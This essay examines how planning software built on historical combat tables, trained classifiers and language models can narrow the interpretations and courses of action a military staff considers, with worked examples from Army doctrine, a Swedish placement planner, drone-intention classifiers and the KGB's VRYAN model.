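# How Models Trained on Past Data Can Narrow the Options Considered in Military Command

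## How a headquarters develops options and where models take part

A military headquarters consists of a commander and a staff, the officers who gather information, develop plans and write orders for subordinate units. The commander usually chooses among plans the staff has prepared. Each candidate plan for accomplishing a mission is a course of action (COA), and the plans that reach the people who decide form the option set. Headquarters increasingly use decision support systems for this work. This software helps people interpret a situation or choose a plan, while a person formally decides. Much of it relies on records of past operations or on numbers that someone set in advance. It can therefore favour one interpretation of events over others that fit the same reports, and it can produce a long list of nearly identical plans.

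### From mission to decision

The U.S. Army's military decision-making process has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and the production of orders. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) explains each step to staff officers. Multinational headquarters follow nearly the same sequence under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect that June. *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook that supplements the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, compares the procedure to a crew-served weapon because a staff needs time and training to master it.

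A hypothetical brigade of a few thousand soldiers has orders to seize a town on the far bank of a river by the next evening. Two bridges and a ford cross the river, and an enemy battalion holds the town.

During mission analysis, the brigade's staff collects facts, assumptions and constraints, then writes a short statement of the problem. The U.S. Army warns its staffs that the way they formulate a problem leads to particular solutions. Meanwhile, intelligence officers work out what the enemy might do. NATO asks them to include a most likely and a most dangerous enemy course of action. Here the enemy will most likely defend the town from prepared positions, but the most dangerous course it could take is to strike when half the brigade is across the river.

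The commander then gives planning guidance, which can name plans the staff should examine and rule out others. The staff also proposes criteria for comparing the plans later. The U.S. Army wants these criteria settled before anyone favours a plan, to remove one source of bias. Each criterion needs a unit of measure and a benchmark. In one of the guide's examples, the benchmark is 136 casualties, and a plan with fewer has an advantage. Staffs may base a benchmark on personal judgement, a current example or historical precedent, so past events can influence the comparison even when no computer is used.

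Course of action (COA) development begins with a sketch of the ground. The staff first draws the expected enemy course of action on it, then generates its own options, so every plan responds to a particular idea of what the enemy will do. If the commander's guidance is vague, the staff can list all the forms of manoeuvre and keep those that the terrain and forces permit. It can also split into teams that each work on a different plan, which is quicker but leaves each team unaware of what the others are doing.

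COA analysis usually takes the form of a wargame. Officers play a plan through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, and note where it breaks down. The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, the same again for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. At that rate, playing three turns for each of three plans takes 6 to 7.5 hours. A staff with three hours has to play fewer turns or fewer plans.

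After the wargame, the staff scores the remaining plans against the criteria, often in a weighted table, and recommends one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another, or ask the staff for a new one.

People therefore deliberately discard options throughout the process. Guidance rules some out in advance, and lack of time rules out others. In an emergency, a NATO commander may tell the staff to develop a single plan. Because no staff considers every option, any assessment of software's effect has to compare it with this practice.

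### Five tests for a course of action

The staff screens each plan before it goes forward. The Army's five tests closely match NATO's, although NATO uses a different name for the fourth.

| Test | U.S. Army | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the resources available? | Feasibility: possible in the likely time, space and resources, and fitted to the operating environment |
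| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | Acceptability: the likely gains justify the forces, casualties, collateral effects and public reaction |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? | Suitability: it accomplishes the mission and keeps to the planning guidance |
| Distinguishable | Is it significantly different from the other solutions? | Exclusivity: it varies enough from the others to show its own advantages and disadvantages |
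| Complete | Does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish? | Completeness and compliance: it answers who, what, when, where, why and broadly how, in keeping with Allied doctrine |

NATO staffs must adjust or reject any plan that fails one of these tests, and must not show it to the commander.

An officer can check whether a plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete by looking at that plan alone, but checking whether it is distinguishable requires comparing it with the others in the option set. Ten plans can each pass the first four tests and still follow the same approach on different timetables. Distinguishability therefore concerns the diversity of the set, meaning how much the plans differ in approach, not how many there are.

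A lack of diversity among the plans makes the later steps less useful. If all the plans share a main effort and a crossing point, they will score much the same on the criteria, and the commander will learn little from comparing them. Merging two plans with the same parts gains nothing. NATO also encourages originality with the opponent in mind, to produce "the least predictable feasible COAs" (courses of action).

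The test becomes laborious as the number of plans grows. A set of *n* plans contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a staff with three plans has three comparisons to make, but a staff with a hundred plans from a program has 4,950. The definitions also do not include a measure that a program could apply. The Army asks for plans that differ "significantly" and NATO asks for plans that are "sufficiently varied", and the staff has to judge what those terms mean.

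### Calculators, trained models and language models

The oldest planning software applies rules and tables that people wrote in advance. For example, Army planners compare the ratio of the two sides' strength at each point of contact with a table of historical minimums. A deliberate attack requires 3 to 1, a hasty attack 2.5 to 1, and a force that is only delaying the enemy 1 to 6. Suppose a program gives the enemy battalion in the town a combat value of 100 and the part of the brigade free to attack a value of 270. The ratio is 2.7 to 1, which is enough for a hasty attack but too low for a deliberate one.

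The combat values and thresholds in that sum are fixed parameters, meaning numbers or rules set before use that do not change with the situation. If the defenders fired most of their ammunition overnight, the ratio would remain 2.7 to 1 until somebody changed the inputs. The U.S. Army calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best", because morale, leadership and maintenance are hard to gauge. It also lets planners rescue a plan that falls short by asking for more forces, taking a risk elsewhere, or carrying out tasks one after another instead of all at once. A program that deletes every plan under the threshold does not give planners these options.

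Militaries have used rule-based software for decades. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the examples of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s. Both contained expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from specialists, and both could engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator had activated that mode.

A trained model instead gets its rules from past examples, called training data. Engineers often label each example with the right answer, such as whether a set of reports preceded a withdrawal or an attack. The program computes an answer for an example, measures the error, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. These numbers are also parameters, but nobody chooses them one by one, and in most systems they stay fixed after training until engineers train the model again.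 Given a new set of reports, the model computes the probability of each explanation, which statisticians write as *P*(explanation | reports).

That estimate is reliable only while conditions resemble the examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. The reports may look different, as when an enemy that used to drive in long columns starts to move two vehicles at a time. Or the reports may look the same but mean something else. For example, radio silence may once have accompanied retreat but may now be routine because transmitters attract artillery. The second kind of shift is harder to notice. The input looks familiar, so the model can assign a high probability to an answer that is no longer right.

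A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a passage, and it writes an answer one fragment at a time. Users can also include documents in the prompt, the text they submit with a request. The model then draws on those documents in its answer without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. This allows a general-purpose model to draft a military plan from a manual in the prompt.

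Staffs can also use language models in the wargame. In *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026), an instructor and two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College describe a trial in which they gave a language model doctrinal manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, then used it to judge the outcome of each turn. In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five companies. The model's output left the friendly side with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent, which the staff thought far too favourable. Asked for its reasoning, the model cited the full air and artillery support listed for the attack and the effects that the doctrinal tables assign to such support. The officers reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, and friendly combat power fell to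 55 per cent. They concluded that the staff had been assuming weak support without noticing it.

The reruns show that the output changed with the tables, but not whether the tables describe such a fight correctly. The trial also shows how the kinds of software combine, since a language model that reads a table of fixed parameters carries those parameters into its answer. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the officers spelled out every friendly action, the results favoured the friendly side, while a shorter prompt gave outcomes they found more realistic.

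### Two separate losses

In the earlier example of the brigade at the river, drones film about thirty vehicles leaving the town during the night, and enemy radio traffic drops. The enemy may be withdrawing, moving to a wood from which it can strike the brigade's flank during the crossing, or faking a withdrawal to draw the brigade forward.

Suppose the brigade's software learned from a past campaign in which departing vehicles and quiet radios nearly always meant retreat. The screen shows "withdrawal" with a high probability and omits other explanations, so the staff plans a pursuit. This is a narrowed interpretation, in which people consider fewer explanations than the evidence allows.

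Suppose instead that the staff keeps considering all three explanations and asks a planning tool for options. The tool returns eight plans, all of which send the main attack over the southern bridge at dawn after an artillery barrage. They differ in which battalion leads and how long the guns fire. None uses the ford, and none cuts the road behind the town so that the garrison runs short of supplies. A narrowed option set has fewer plans than the situation permits or, as in this case, many plans that differ little.

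Considering only one reading of the enemy can also narrow a staff's own options. Staffs work out the enemy's expected course of action before their own, so a single reading early in the night will shape every plan by morning. The two problems need different remedies. A second opinion on the drone footage won't help if a tool always proposes attacking over the southern bridge, and a tool that can propose many manoeuvres will still produce eight kinds of pursuit if its only input is "withdrawal".

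### Software in use in late 2026

The most widespread American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines sensor reports, imagery, unit positions and logistics data in one shared picture and helps staffs act on it. XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, with little success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022 the corps needed 20 people using Maven to do the targeting work that 2,000 had done in Iraq in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command, the top level of American operational headquarters, had licences.

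Systems of this type can affect both how a headquarters interprets a situation and which options it develops. The uses that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list include highlighting unusual enemy behaviour for a combatant commander and suggesting ways to deter it. They also include showing a corps artillery officer the likely threats and the units best able to engage them.

U.S. European Command has built its own planning environment, largely on Maven. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025), written by three people who serve at the command, reports that the environment connects more than 150 live data sources. One of its tools is a digital decision support matrix, a table of if/and/then conditions that staff officers previously updated by hand in PowerPoint. A typical entry might read, "If the enemy crosses a certain line, and our first battalion is down to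 60 per cent strength, then commit the reserve." The digital version links incoming data to these entries and gives the staff recommendations. According to the paper, using models to generate and evaluate whole courses of action was an aim as of April 2025.

The Pentagon added Agent Network in June 2026. According to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets. GenAI.mil serves more of the department, giving its workforce access to commercial language models. Since August 2026 these have included ChatGPT Mil, for document-heavy planning and logistics work. The Air Force has tested plan-writing software in short trials at Nellis Air Force Base.

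### COA-GPT

The Army's research laboratory has worked for several years on a language model tool for COA development. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the first version, which used two OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, now long superseded. The prompt contained excerpts of doctrine, including six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack. The user added the mission, the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. Within seconds the program returned several plans, each with a name, a purpose and a diagram. The user picked one and asked for changes in ordinary language.

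Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy units, which drove to fixed defensive positions and fired on anything within range. Each friendly unit received one order at the start, either to advance to a point or to engage a particular enemy, and followed it until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back over the river.

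The COA-GPT paper reports that its system produced sound plans faster than both an expert human and programs that had learned the game by trial and error. It evaluates plans by total score and casualties on each side. These figures show how well one plan performs against one scripted opponent. Assessing how much the proposed plans differed from each other would have required a separate measure.

COA-GPT has since become a testbed in which researchers swap components in and out. The Army took it to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, an experiment that ran from 17 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, reports that leaders at several levels of command can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map and use it to generate and compare options. It remains experimental. The laboratory next plans to study how such tools change the traditional duties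 of a planning staff and which skills planners will then need most.

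## How past combat becomes fixed parameters in planning software

A program that compares plans has to estimate who would win fights that have not happened. Rule-based planners start from combat values and force ratios, as in the earlier example of the town by the river, and then look up the likely losses in a table. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has published one such planner, which recommends where a mechanized battalion should place its platoons. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail for a reader to trace a number from its table to the final recommendation.

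### From combat values to a recommended placement

The test scenario takes place on Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. An enemy battalion of sixteen platoons, thirteen of infantry in BMP-3 armoured vehicles and three with T-80 tanks, drives west along several roads. The defender has between one and sixteen platoons of similar types. The map contains fourteen "boxes", areas where the two sides can fight, and the program looks for the best box for each defending platoon.

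Each type of unit has a combat value. A battalion of infantry in American M2 Bradley vehicles counts as 1.00 and a battalion of M1A1 tanks as 1.19. On the enemy side, a BMP-3 battalion counts as 0.65 and a battalion of 51 T-80 tanks as 1.28. The program treats a platoon as one sixteenth of its battalion and adds up each side's platoons:

*C* = Σ (*v* × *r*) / (16 × *s*)

Here *v* is the value in the table, and *s* is the number of battalions that the entry covers, which is 1 for a battalion and 3 for a brigade. The share of its strength that a platoon still has is *r*, which starts at 1 and falls during combat, while *v* and *s* never change. Six Bradley platoons and one tank platoon therefore total (6 × 1.00 + 1.19) / 16, or 0.45, compared with 0.77 for the whole enemy battalion.

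When the two sides meet in a box, the program divides one total by the other and looks up the losses in a table from the U.S. Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The table has a row for each kind of fight, such as a hasty attack on a deliberate defence, and a column for each force ratio from 1:4 to 4:1. Arrival times determine the row, so a platoon that reaches its box well before the enemy counts as a deliberate defence. If such a defender has the same combat value as the attacker, it loses 15 per cent of its strength and the attacker loses 40 per cent. The program subtracts the losses, works out the new ratio and repeats the step until one side falls to 30 per cent of its initial strength and leaves the simulation. A second table, which lists historical advance rates and still includes a column for horse cavalry, determines how long the fight lasts.

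Once all the fighting has ended, the program gives the placement a score:

*X* = 1.1 × (enemy value left) − 0.2 × (own value left)

Lower scores are better. The weights give priority to stopping a breakthrough, since a point of enemy strength that gets through counts five and a half times as much as a point of the defender's strength. A commander who needed the battalion intact for the next day might choose different weights.

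### Two quintillion placements

If every platoon is treated as unique, sixteen platoons can be placed in fourteen boxes in 14<sup>16</sup> ways, or about 2.17 × 10<sup>18</sup>. If thirteen are identical infantry platoons and three are identical tank platoons, there are about 5.8 billion distinct placements, which is still far too many to simulate.

The program therefore starts with 256 placements spread evenly across the possibilities. It picks one, more likely a high-scoring one, and moves one platoon to another box, usually nearby. Or it combines two placements, taking each platoon's box from one or the other. This second method is a genetic algorithm, the technique behind FOX-GA, an earlier American planner. After simulating the new placement, the program adds it to the list and removes the worst one. It stops when the forty best placements have not changed for seventeen rounds.

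With ten defending platoons, the search simulates about 4,500 placements and takes an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. The smallest force that stops the enemy is seven platoons. The best plan for seven puts five of the six infantry platoons in one box and the sixth further forward, where it meets the enemy first. Because many high-scoring placements look alike, the program groups them and displays the best one from each group.

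Several things stay the same in every one of these simulations.

| Element | What the planner does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy movement | Each enemy platoon follows a route from a 2003 simulation until it loses a fight | An enemy that turns back, changes roads or responds to a defeat nearby |
| Own movement | Every platoon takes the shortest road at 30 km/h | Slow vehicles, traffic jams or a deliberate delay |
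| Terrain and weather | The program ignores both | Forest, high ground or fog that helps one side |
| Contact between boxes | A platoon that meets the enemy on the road drops out, and the plan receives a severe penalty | An ambush on the move |
| End of a fight | Combat continues until one side reaches 0.3 | A planned withdrawal after the first exchange of fire |

The program's plans differ only in where they place each platoon. After a victory, the program searches again for where to place the surviving platoons. No plan includes a minefield, a demolished bridge or a raid on the enemy's fuel, because the program has no way to represent them. A human staff might produce only three plans and still cover more kinds of action than the program's entire search.

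This scope is reasonable for a research program, and Schubert and colleagues state its simplifications openly. The risk is that headquarters staff may see that the software has examined thousands of options and conclude that little remains to consider.

### Changing one combat value

A smaller example, using the paper's own values and loss table, shows how much can depend on a single entry. Five enemy infantry platoons in wheeled BTR-80 carriers advance along each of two roads. The defender has two Bradley platoons in prepared positions. They can defend one road each or both defend the same road, with no time to switch afterwards.

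The table gives a BTR-80 battalion a value of 0.36. If we leave out the division by sixteen, which affects both sides equally, each enemy group has a value of 5 × 0.36 = 1.80. A lone Bradley platoon has a value of 1.00, so it fights at a ratio of 0.56 to 1.

In a deliberate defence against a deliberate attack, the break-even ratio of defender to attacker is 0.5 to 1. At that ratio, both sides lose 20 per cent in each round, so the ratio stays the same. A defender with a higher ratio gains on the attacker each round and eventually wins, while one with a lower ratio loses. Both lone platoons have a ratio of 0.56, so they hold their roads.

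Now suppose the enemy infantry receives a new anti-tank missile. An analyst raises the infantry's value to 0.51, the figure the table gives for infantry in the older BMP-1 and BMP-2 vehicles. Each enemy group now has a value of 2.55, and a lone defending platoon fights at only 0.39 to 1.

| Enemy battalion's value | Placement | Enemy value left | Own value left | Score *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
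| 0.36 | One platoon on each road | 0 | 0.80 | **−0.16** |
| 0.36 | Both on one road | 1.80 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.51 | One platoon on each road | 3.18 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 0.51 | Both on one road | 2.55 | 1.28 | **2.55** |

These results come from applying the loss table round by round, interpolating linearly between its columns and ending the last round when one side reaches 0.3. The best placement is one platoon on each road at the old value, but at the new value it is better to hold one road with both platoons and leave the other open.

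If nobody updates the entry, the program will keep recommending one platoon on each road, with a score that indicates victory. According to the same loss table, the defender would now lose both platoons with that placement, and 62 per cent of each enemy group's strength would get through. The output would not show the problem, because the program also computes the score from the outdated value.

### What a force ratio summarises

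Schubert and colleagues took their combat values from a 2021 version of a force ratio calculator and from *Combat Power Analysis is Combat Power Density* (Zanella, 2012), in which an Army major at Fort Leavenworth traces the origins of such calculators. The college at Fort Leavenworth last updated its own version, an Excel workbook, in 1999. The Army had designed the method for opponents with Soviet equipment and doctrine.

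The workbook is a variant of a model from the early 1970s, which gave each weapon an index:

*W* = *c*<sub>f</sub>*F* + *c*<sub>m</sub>*M* + *c*<sub>s</sub>*S*

*F*, *M* and *S* stand for firepower, mobility and survivability, and each *c* is a weight. To compare one category of weapon with another, the modellers surveyed 109 mid-ranking NATO officers and combined their opinions. A force ratio can therefore reflect a good deal of peacetime judgement as well as the record of past battles.

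Adding up such values also makes all units interchangeable. In the 1999 workbook, a battalion of Apache attack helicopters has a value of 5.00 and a light infantry battalion 0.4. Zanella asks whether the helicopters would be 12.5 times as effective if the mission were to seize and hold ground in thick jungle. The sum also leaves out what tanks, infantry and artillery gain by working together. Planning software that uses these totals will tend to undervalue plans that depend on a particular combination of units.

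Force ratios such as the 3 to 1 minimum for a deliberate attack are supposed to summarise many battles in one number, but sources differ on what the number means. The Army's 2010 planning manual gives a force that meets the historical ratio a 50 per cent chance of success. The research organisation RAND documented a version in 1992 in which attacker and defender lose equal fractions of their strength at 3 to 1. The Dupuy Institute chose this version for its own tests. In the Swedish planner's loss table, the two sides' fractional losses are equal at 2 to 1 for a deliberate attack on a deliberate defence. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) concludes that the Army's ratios have no proven validity and could refer to manpower, firepower or combat power, which leaves it unclear what planners should count.

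A debate in the late 1980s shows how hard it is to test the 3 to 1 rule against history. Joshua Epstein, a defence analyst, used an Army database of 601 battles and found that in 59 per cent of them the attacker had won with less than a 3 to 1 advantage. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, defended the rule, citing wargames at Fort Leavenworth and the agreement of military experts in many countries. Zanella, who recounts the exchange, notes that four outside reviewers had found problems with the database and concludes that Epstein's figures neither prove nor disprove the rule.

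If Epstein's count is even roughly right, a program that deletes every attack below 3 to 1 would delete many attacks like ones that succeeded. But the count does not give the odds for an average attack, because commanders who attacked with fewer troops probably had other reasons for confidence, such as surprise or a demoralised enemy. A force ratio leaves out those reasons, which a staff would need to judge whether an unusual plan could work.

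*An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019) argues that continued use of force ratios may create "unwanted mental constraints" for planners. Christian bases this on the history of Army doctrine, which has used the ratios inconsistently and for different purposes. Showing how strong the effect is would require an experiment with planning staffs.

### How few of these models have passed a test

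To validate a combat model, researchers would enter the starting conditions of battles not used to build it, then compare the predicted losses with the real ones. Combat models are harder to validate than models of a missile's flight path, which follows physical laws and can be tested by firing another missile. Nobody can repeat a battle with one condition changed, and records of enemy strength are often poor.

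Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) write in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that few models of tactics or operations have passed such a test, apart from those based on physics. They cite a 2022 review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada of the literature on automated support for battle decisions. Probasco and colleagues add that commanders receive such models anyway, to help them think through the many factors in a campaign.

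*Automated Support for Battle Operational-Strategic Decision-Making* (2021), an earlier doctoral thesis by the review's lead author, makes a similar point. It tests its own model on three Second World War battles (Crete, Iwo Jima and Kursk), which is more testing than most models receive. But to apply the results today, it has to assume that land combat has not essentially changed since 1945. Applying any table of historical losses to the present requires a similar assumption, and three old battles cannot show whether it holds for an army that faces cheap drones.

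The Swedish experiments instead measure how quickly the search finds placements with good scores and how much the best score varies between runs. The scores come from the loss table, so the finding that seven platoons can stop sixteen is a consequence of the table. It would be a forecast for Rådmansö only if the table were accurate for that ground and those forces.

### Why planners still use fixed parameters

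One advantage of fixed parameters is that people can inspect them. In the example of the two roads, an officer can trace the change of plan to one entry and calculate that a lone platoon holds its road only while the enemy's value stays below 0.40. Nobody can do this with a trained classifier, because its many internal numbers have no individual meaning.

A reader can also find mistakes in the loss table that Schubert and colleagues print. In the table, a deliberate defender with a 2 to 1 advantage destroys 65 per cent of the attacking force in a round, but one with a 3 to 1 advantage destroys only 30 per cent, and one with a 4 to 1 advantage destroys 60 per cent. This may be only a misprint in the paper, but if the program uses the same numbers, it could rate a placement lower because it has an extra platoon.

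Calculations with fixed parameters are also repeatable. Two officers who enter the same forces and the same kind of fight will get the same loss estimates, so they can argue about the inputs. The Swedish search includes random draws, so its best placement can differ between runs, but the table it uses does not change.

The planner's third advantage is speed. It simulates about ten placements a second, whereas a staff needs most of a working day to wargame three plans by hand. A staff could use that speed to test the parameters by running the program with an enemy value of 0.36, then 0.51, then 0.65, and seeing which placements do well at all three. Uncertainty about the value would then be a reason to keep several plans.

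Supporters also argue that measurement makes planning fairer. Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* argues that comparing measurable quantities increases objectivity and may reduce cognitive bias under pressure. That is plausible for a tired officer with a favourite plan. But the table still contains the judgements of the people who set its values, and those judgements affect every plan in the same direction.

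### Force ratios in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon under Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara relied heavily on quantitative analysis. The American headquarters in Saigon used a force ratio to measure its position and, according to Zanella, justified its requests for troops by showing how much each additional battalion would improve the overall ratio.

The headquarters used a ratio of counterinsurgents to insurgents to work out how many troops the war required. It initially aimed for 10 to 1, but there were too few American troops to reach that against a very large Viet Cong force, so it adopted the 3 to 1 ratio from conventional warfare. This cut the requirement by 70 per cent. Against an enemy with the equivalent of 100 battalions, for example, the target would fall from 1,000 battalions to 300.

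The 1966 requirements also assigned combat values, counting one American battalion as equal to two South Vietnamese or Viet Cong battalions. The staff projected how the Viet Cong would grow and recommended sending 24 more combat battalions, which would count as 48. A measure like this favors sending battalions, because each one improves the force ratio by a known amount. A plan to protect villages differently or win over local officials does not change the ratio, however well it works.

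The approach outlasted the war. William DePuy, who had helped introduce such measures in Saigon in 1964 as a brigadier general, later became the first head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. Under him, the Army published its 1976 operations manual, which had charts of weapon effects on almost every page. Zanella treats this manual as the baseline for the combat power models in later Army doctrine.

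### The KGB's computer model

Fixed parameters can also narrow how a government interprets its opponent. In 1981, Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A CIA study (1997) describes RYAN, a collection programme that looked for such signs, and a major war scare in the Soviet Union in 1983. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, also had a computer model with nearly the same name, VRYAN.

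The fullest official American account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the government partly declassified in 2015. The model, which the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using in 1979, contained 40,000 weighted elements. The board had no access to the individual elements, but its sources reported that these reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

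The model expressed all this as one number by fixing American power at 100 and calculating Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB would report that it could not guarantee the country's security |

Because the scale was relative, faster growth in the American economy could have lowered the Soviet value even if the Soviet Union had lost no weapons. The scale also included labour and raw materials, which mattered greatly in a war that lasted years but would have little effect on a missile exchange that took half an hour.

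The model may still have been right that the Soviet Union was vulnerable. Similar American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The weaker step was inferring American intentions from American strength. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a low number as a warning of attack. But the model would have produced the same number if the Americans were stronger and had no plan to attack.

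The model's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The Politburo, the top leadership body, reportedly received its results monthly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that a seemingly scientific model appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. But the board found no evidence of contingency plans based on the model's results and no apparent link to military operational plans. Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm, including new American missiles in Europe and hostile speeches from Washington.

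The premise also guided intelligence collection. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told KGB officers at a conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB instructed its officers in the United States to find evidence of an imminent attack, and some officers in the field thought that rushed deadlines had produced badly designed requirements. Such instructions bring in reports that fit one explanation, and headquarters is less likely to hear about ordinary activity that points to another.

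## How a trained model settles on one reading of a situation

KGB officers abroad had orders to look for evidence of one explanation. A trained model can have a similar limit, because its designers usually decide before it receives any reports which explanations it can select from.

### From observations to probabilities

Some trained models infer what enemy aircraft intend to do. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that classifies drones. It takes nine measurements of each drone, including speed, height, heading and radar status, at twelve successive moments. The model, a neural network made of layers of simple calculations, combines these 108 numbers into a score for each of six intentions: attack, retreat, electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance and feint.

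The last step converts scores into probabilities. Most classifiers use a formula called softmax:

*P*(*k*) = *e*<sup>*s*(*k*)</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>*s*(*j*)</sup>

Here *s*(*k*) is the score of explanation *k*, and the sum runs over every explanation *j* on the list. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example of the brigade at the river, thirty vehicles are leaving the town and the enemy's radios are quiet. A model might produce the scores below. The last column shows what happens if the designers never thought of a flank attack and the other two scores stay the same.

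| Explanation | Score | Probability, full list | Probability, shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 3.0 | 82% | 92% |
| Attack on the brigade's flank | 1.0 | 11% | not on the list |
| Faked withdrawal | 0.5 | 7% | 8% |

The shorter list makes withdrawal look more certain because the flank attack's 11 per cent has been divided between the two remaining explanations. The brigade has learned nothing new about the enemy. The vehicles may also be carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital, but neither list includes that explanation, so the model gives it no probability.

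An explanation that starts with a probability of 1 per cent can become more likely as evidence comes in, but one that starts at zero stays there, because each update multiplies the old probability by a factor. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a CIA paper from the 1970s, told analysts to replace any zero with a very small number for this reason. Software users cannot do that for an explanation the program does not include.

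### Who writes the list

The lists of intentions differ a good deal between research groups. Niu and colleagues compare five earlier lists, which have between four and eight intentions. Only the longest includes civil flight, so a program using any of the other four would have to assign an airliner that strayed into the area to a military category.

*A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* explains that designers draw up such a list by considering the type of operation, the enemy's equipment and the tasks it might carry out. A list for underwater targets might have only avoidance, patrol and attack. Experts in air warfare then label the training examples, so the model learns to reproduce their judgement. *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information* adds the assumption that an aircraft must follow certain laws of position, speed, radar use and manoeuvre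 to achieve a particular purpose. Designers take those laws from past combat, so an opponent who finds a new way to attack would break them.

A model can score well on tests and still have this problem. The drone classifier gets 98.25 per cent of its 3,200 test examples right, but every example belongs to one of the six intentions, so the test cannot show what happens with a seventh. In tests with missing measurements, accuracy fell to 86.5 per cent with 40 per cent of the data gone and to 45.6 per cent with 70 per cent gone.

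Broad categories can cover every case but hide important differences. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses only two labels, attacking and non-attacking, and reports 93 per cent accuracy. Every aircraft fits one of these labels, but a "non-attacking" aircraft could be scouting, jamming radars or lost, and a commander would respond differently to each. The labels in this dataset also came from rules, so the 93 per cent measures agreement with those rules.

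Human analysts use closed lists too. Schweitzer's office tracked four possibilities for the Middle East over the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian renunciation of its disengagement agreement. The four probabilities had to add up to 1, although the analysts knew the list was incomplete. Schweitzer quotes the elder Moltke, the Prussian field marshal, who observed that an enemy with three apparent courses of action usually took a fourth. The analysts could add a hypothesis in the next round, but adding one to a classifier requires new training examples, which may not exist if the enemy has never taken that action before.

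### Base rates

An event's base rate is its frequency in comparable past cases, and a classifier learns base rates from its training data. In the drone dataset, 24 per cent of the examples are surveillance and 16 per cent are attacks, so when the measurements fit both equally well, the model will tend to favour surveillance. Those percentages may not match what enemy drones do in a particular war.

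Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with new evidence. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, written after research at the CIA, uses its simplest form:

*R* = *P* × *L*

*P* is the odds of one explanation against another before the evidence arrives, and *R* is the odds afterwards. *L*, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops deploy to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, *L* is 2.

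Suppose a neighbouring country has massed troops at the border many times, for an exercise in 95 per cent of cases and for an attack in 5 per cent. This time, satellite images show field hospitals, which are four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. The odds of an attack rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17 per cent (20/115). An analyst who began with even odds would reach 4:1, or 80 per cent, from the same images.

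Further reports have the following effect if each is also four times likelier before an attack.

| Reports received | Probability of attack, starting from 5% | Probability of attack, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 94% |
| 3 | 77% | 98% |

A screen that displays only the most likely explanation would show "exercise" after the first and second reports, then switch to "attack" after the third. An officer watching it would not know that the probability of attack had already risen ninefold by the second report.

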